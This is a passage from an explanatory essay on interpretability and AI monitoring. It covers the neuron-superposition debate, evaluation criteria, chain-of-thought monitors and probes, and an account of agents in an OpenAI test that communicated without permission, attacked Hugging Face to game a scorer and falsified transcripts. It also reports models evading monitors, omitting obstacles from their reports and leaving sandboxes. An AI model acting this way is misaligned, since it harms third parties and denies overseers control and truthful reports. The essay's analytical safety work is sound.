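Researchers built such substitutes because the model's own parts seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a unit in a network that computes one number from many others. Early studies found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The best-known, in the vision model InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. If that is right, understanding the network first requires separating the concepts, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which may introduce errors.

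Nick Cammarata, who had helped to develop this view, rejected it on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the famous neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, but rounded shapes reduce its response, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

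In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. Sampling error would be about 4 points either way. For the newer and larger Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of these "poles" have one main function. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and this audit preliminary.

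The growth from 1.7 to 90 per cent is less dramatic than it looks because, as the newsletter thezvi points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable. They concern different models, and the 2023 project graded written descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activity, whereas the new figures depend on a judgement about what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look mixed. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

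The objection about definitions can be tested. "Things related to do-it-yourself" may seem like one meaning to someone who has already seen what the neuron responds to. A stricter test would give another person only the description and ask which new texts will activate the neuron. Cammarata's colleagues at the start-up Goodfire took up this kind of test in their technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that neurons can be described concisely, that they are predictable, and that only a few of them matter at a time.

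Researchers outside Goodfire support parts of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that tracing a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John", whether it refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron becomes active did not mention "John", so a neuron may seem to represent unrelated concepts because researchers have described its inputs and ignored its output.

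Even if most neurons have one meaning, explaining a decision means following many of them together. For each token (a word or part of a word), Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 models and allowed the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. An inspector may therefore have much more to read in a larger model, even if its individual neurons are easier to interpret.

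Nanda also doubts that a correct label for every neuron would show what the neurons do together. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, which gives Cammarata's side some hope. A deceptive plan might also be spread across many neurons, and nobody has yet shown that researchers would recognise it from its parts.

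### Five ways to check an account of a model's internals

Disputes like this are hard to settle when each research group chooses its own measure of success. Barez and colleagues say that studies often report hand-picked examples, omit simple baselines, and focus more on whether people understand an explanation than on whether it is true. They propose judging every method by five criteria.

| Criterion | What researchers check |
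|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the parts of the model with the highest scores also have the largest effects when someone alters them |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour those parts account for |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives a new random start, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it |
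| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it |

Causal validity involves two simple ratios:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the parts switched off / normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only those parts active / normal performance)

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of two-digit sums right, but only 9 per cent when researchers switch off the path that finds the last digit. That path's necessity is 0.9. If the model also gets only 9 per cent right when that path works alone, its sufficiency is 0.1. Someone who measured only necessity might conclude that this path is how the model adds, and miss the path that estimates the size of the answer.

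Models can also have backup mechanisms. If researchers switch off one path and another takes over, the first will appear to matter little even though the model normally uses it. Backups can make repairs fail too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a developer who reports removing the mechanism behind a deceptive behaviour when a backup has appeared in its place.

Explanations in words need particular care. Some tools train a second language model to describe the first model's activations. Barez and colleagues warn that the second model may work out the original prompt and guess a plausible explanation from it, as a person could without seeing any activations. They report that recent studies found this to be severe and widespread in existing tools. The human test can expose this problem. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the activation-reading tools did not help AI agents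 predict how a model's behaviour would change, so a similar test with people seems worth doing before anyone relies on these tools.

Meeting all five criteria would take a lot of resources, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures are possible and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. For now, the list mainly helps readers of a claim about a model's internals ask which of the five checks the researchers carried out.

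### Uses that tolerate mistakes and uses that don't

An unfaithful explanation does little damage if someone tests it before acting. If an attribution highlights a hospital's tag on an X-ray and a test shows that the model ignores the tag, the engineer has wasted only an hour. Anthropic's researchers likewise treated their interpretation of the Russian answers as a lead and searched the training data to check it.

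Even an unreliable tool can be worth using for leads. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit finds it in 15 per cent of attempts, the top of the range in Anthropic's experiment with its newer tool. Suppose the audit also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of models without such an aim. An alarm then raises the chance that the model has a hidden aim from 10 to 25 per cent, which is well short of proof but enough to justify a closer look.

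If the same audit finds nothing, that is very little evidence that the model is safe, because the chance of a hidden aim falls only from 10 to about 9 per cent. Repeating the audit would help if each attempt were independent, but a method that can't detect a particular aim may miss it every time. To certify that a model is safe, an auditor needs to know how much the method misses, and explanations of internals are weakest at showing this. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports finding no mechanism for deception. The report could be accurate even if the other 70 per cent contains such a mechanism.

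Reasons given to the people affected by a decision need to be more accurate than the leads an engineer works from, because those people usually can't test them. The refused applicant can check whether the missed payments are hers, but she can't rerun the bank's model without them to find out whether they were why it refused her. If the letter gives the wrong reason, she may spend a year improving something that made no difference, or fail to challenge an unlawful refusal. The bank can run that test, so it should have to check the explanation before it sends the letter.

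## Can a monitor work without insight into the model?

The bank can compare its model's predictions with defaults each month without any insight into the model. With language models, explaining and monitoring are less distinct, because some monitors use the same material that people use for explanations, such as the model's activations and the reasoning it writes before it acts. A monitor can use this material without determining why the model acted as it did.

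Suppose the grain store's agent can't find the building's volume. It assumes 2,000 cubic metres, works out the amount of fumigant from that and places an order.

| What the monitor reads | What it might notice | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | An unusually large order | A normal-looking order based on a guess |
| Written reasoning | A sentence in which the agent decides to assume a volume | A guess the agent never writes down |
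| Activations | A pattern that accompanied guessing in earlier examples | A problem nobody trained the monitor to detect |

### Warnings in the model's own words

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a language model that reads another model's reasoning, often together with its actions. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's monitors look for behaviour including deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards. The monitors notify staff of suspicious cases, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour.

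A model's written reasoning may be useful to a monitor even when it is incomplete. An explanation has to include whatever mattered to the decision, but a monitor may need only one revealing sentence. In the hint tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent carries out a forbidden plan in ten steps, with a 25 per cent chance at each step that its reasoning reveals the plan. If those chances were independent, the reasoning would reveal the plan at least once in 94 per cent of cases (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94). They probably aren't independent, because whatever keeps the plan out of the text at one step may keep it out at the others.

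Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect more signs for a monitor to detect when a task is hard. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If a task takes more steps in sequence than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people do long division on paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without notes, and following a professor's hint doesn't require them either, but a long attack on a computer network probably does.

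Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this a weaker basis for monitoring, because further training could remove the tendency. Even when a task is hard enough that a model must write out its reasoning, others may not be able to understand the text.

### Why the warnings may be getting weaker

Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning a less reliable source of warnings. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the developer can't tell from the reasoning which has happened.

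Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic accidentally put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning during training. Redwood, which studies ways to control AI systems that people can't trust, warns that researchers might then overlook misbehaviour or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models could also inherit the problem if developers start training them on the affected reasoning. Redwood notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on written reasoning when it argues in its risk report that its models are safe.

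The newest models give more cause for concern. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, as the grain store's agent would if it didn't tell the manager about the missing volume. The two models did about equally well on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

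thezvi concludes that this kind of monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will. That goes further than the evidence, since a model that can evade a monitor in some tests won't necessarily do so in ordinary use. The newsletter itself accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both reasoning and actions.

Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest something similar. The model is better at acting covertly than its predecessors, though Anthropic doesn't think the difference is large enough to overturn its safety argument (thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Compared with other recent Claude models, it also more often expresses suspicion that it is being tested. The exception is Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

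That suspicion makes good test results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives results from a separate set of audits, in which an investigator used interpretability tools to judge whether a model had treated the situation as a test and acted differently because of it.

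| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox | Audits in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The newer Mythos model behaves better and recognises more tests, but awareness probably isn't the whole explanation for the improvement. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1, with almost the same awareness score. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the sandbox results for awareness.

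### How a probe works

The audits in the last column of the table relied on activations because a model may treat a situation as a test without writing that down. A probe is the simplest monitor of this kind. It applies logistic regression to the activations, converting their weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the a's are activations at one place in the model, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns large positive sums into scores near 1 and large negative sums into scores near 0. The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

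For example, a probe might read only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and b = −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which gives a score of about 0.65. The probe would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

To train a probe, a developer collects texts that have the property and texts that don't, runs the model on them and records its activations. A program then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The developer doesn't need to understand what the individual activations represent, but does need examples that resemble real use. If all the harmful examples concern chemistry and all the harmless ones concern cooking, the probe may learn to detect chemistry, much as the bone model learned to rely on a hospital's tag.

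A probe that reads 4,096 of a model's activations takes about 8,000 multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word, because the model has already computed the activations. A language model with 8 billion weights takes roughly 16 billion, or two million times as many. A chain-of-thought monitor takes far more computation than a probe because a second language model has to read the whole text.

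In work on probes for Gemini published in 2026, Google DeepMind researchers tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs performed badly on inputs much longer than their training examples. This could happen if a probe averages its scores over a text. Suppose 20 harmful words score 0.9 each and all other words score 0.05. The average is 0.475 in a text of 40 words but only 0.052 in one of 10,000. A probe can give more weight to the highest scores instead, but a long harmless text then has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

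The new designs handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed varied training examples to work well across different kinds of input. As with Anthropic's weapons filters, combining methods worked well. A probe paired with a language model that checked some of the cases gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google has since used probes to guard public versions of Gemini.

A score of 0.97 from a deception probe doesn't explain the model's decision. The model might be deceiving the user or writing a story about a liar. Henry (2026), who builds probes, acknowledges in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that his probes detect the presence of concepts, not intentions. He also cites research in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

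### Interpretability as one layer

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers now prioritize this kind of practical use. In December 2025 they announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now choose a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for a real safety goal and check whether a method helps with that task. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as probes or reading a model's chain of thought, and trying complex ones only if those fail.

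The team made the change partly because sparse autoencoders had disappointed them. They spent the first half of 2024 improving measures of how well these tools reconstructed a model's activations, but learned little about whether the tools were useful. On practical tasks, they found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected reasons for a model's behaviour. But when someone already knew which concept to look for, plain probes detected it better, Nanda (2025) told a conference in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

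Henry's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but in more than 80 per cent of them its output described the scenario as a possible test. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of sentences, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real, and used the difference to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Henry reports that the model then misbehaved in 0 to 5 per cent of cases with most versions of this change, and in up to 8 or 9 per cent with some. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect.

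The researchers learned that the original result of zero was too reassuring without having to explain any single decision. They didn't conclude that Sonnet 4.5 had been scheming. Its predecessor had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of cases, and Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles.

Nanda sees interpretability as one layer of protection among several, "not a silver bullet". He thinks it is useful even if it misses a lot, provided it doesn't miss the same things as the other layers. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor misses 20 of 100 dangerous actions and a probe alone misses 50. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss about 10. If the probe misses every case that the monitor misses, they still miss 20, and the probe adds only false alarms. The two might well fail in different cases, since a model can leave something out of its reasoning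 that still shows in its activations.

In an update of 3 December 2026, Anthropic also shifted its interpretability research towards monitoring and finding the causes of misbehaviour. Nanda, too, thinks finding these causes is a good use of interpretability skills. For example, a model that puts a security hole in important monitoring code may be confused or may be acting deliberately, and he doubts that anyone will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

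### The case for still seeking full understanding

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead". Others think Google DeepMind gave it up too early. One critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers can seldom tell in advance what a deep discovery will be good for. Newton, the critic says, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and a rule that favours work with a visible use would have steered him away from it. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can reduce the risks from AI considerably.

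*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical objection that explaining a model takes extra work, yet the pragmatic approach compares methods that attempt it with methods that don't. Research then survives if it does well on the chosen task, whether or not it shows how the model works. The essay argues that tools that describe activations in words fail on both understanding and results, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the tool can falsely report the thoughts it is supposed to detect. It urges researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving results.

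Another reason to want more than probes is that a probe, like a test or a filter, can only detect a danger someone has already thought of. If researchers could read most of what a model computes, as Cammarata hopes, they might find a danger they weren't looking for.

Google DeepMind's team thinks near-complete understanding of models still looks far off, though it doesn't rule it out or ask others to stop pursuing it. Anthropic's audits for hidden aims had a low success rate when auditors lacked the training data, which supports this view. Probes already protect real systems, so an operator who needs a monitor this year has little reason to wait. A funder planning ten years ahead could reasonably support both practical tools such as probes and research into near-complete understanding.

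### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the activity that followed came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

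Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could pass without solving the task.

OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
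| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had compromised the service, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that made it stop the test | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
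| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity | Staff began to stop the test |

The tools that raised these alarms monitored networks and services, so they needed no insight into the models. They detected real trouble two weeks before the attack, but staff didn't recognise how serious it was. The agents' reasoning might have helped most at that point. METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. A responder who had read something like that on 27 June might have stopped the test, although this is a guess about how people act under pressure.

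No one received an alert about that reasoning in time. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly when its employees used models for programming, and much less in research like this. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach began on 11 July, the page would have come more than nine days before the alert that led staff to stop the test.

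The claim is plausible, because OpenAI found that when agents in these runs tried to deceive the automatic graders, they were highly explicit about it in their chains of thought. But the claim comes only from OpenAI, which made it after it knew what had happened. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, points out that finding misbehaviour in one agent's record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of them. An alert also prevents nothing if the person who answers it lets the test continue, as happened on 27 June.

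A monitor that focused on the agents' actions might have been enough. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent can carry them out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. The incident therefore shows that OpenAI needed to monitor its research better, but not that the monitor had to read the agents' reasoning.

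### Looking for the cause afterwards

The investigators did depend on that reasoning. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, working from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent wrote and did. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use.

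OpenAI used the same kind of evidence to look for causes. It reviewed the research model's reasoning from training and found that cheating and probing parts of the computer system outside the task had both become more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. In some cases, training had rewarded an agent for getting the right result by forbidden means, which made such behaviour more likely later. OpenAI could therefore find a probable cause and plan changes to its training without an explanation of the model's internals.

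This method works only while what models write reveals what they are doing. After such incidents, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is the company's own inquiry into a different case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute.

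Henry searched the METR and OpenAI reports on the Hugging Face attack for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none. He concludes that, judging by the reports, nobody examined the main model's internals. METR's researchers couldn't even question that model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So the incident isn't evidence that interpretability fails in such cases, or that a probe would have raised the alarm sooner. Google DeepMind's team had warned that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with agents working on long tasks in complicated settings.

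OpenAI has responded by using significantly more computing power to read its models' reasoning, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It is relying more on this reasoning while its newest model, in OpenAI's own tests, has become better at evading the monitors that read it.
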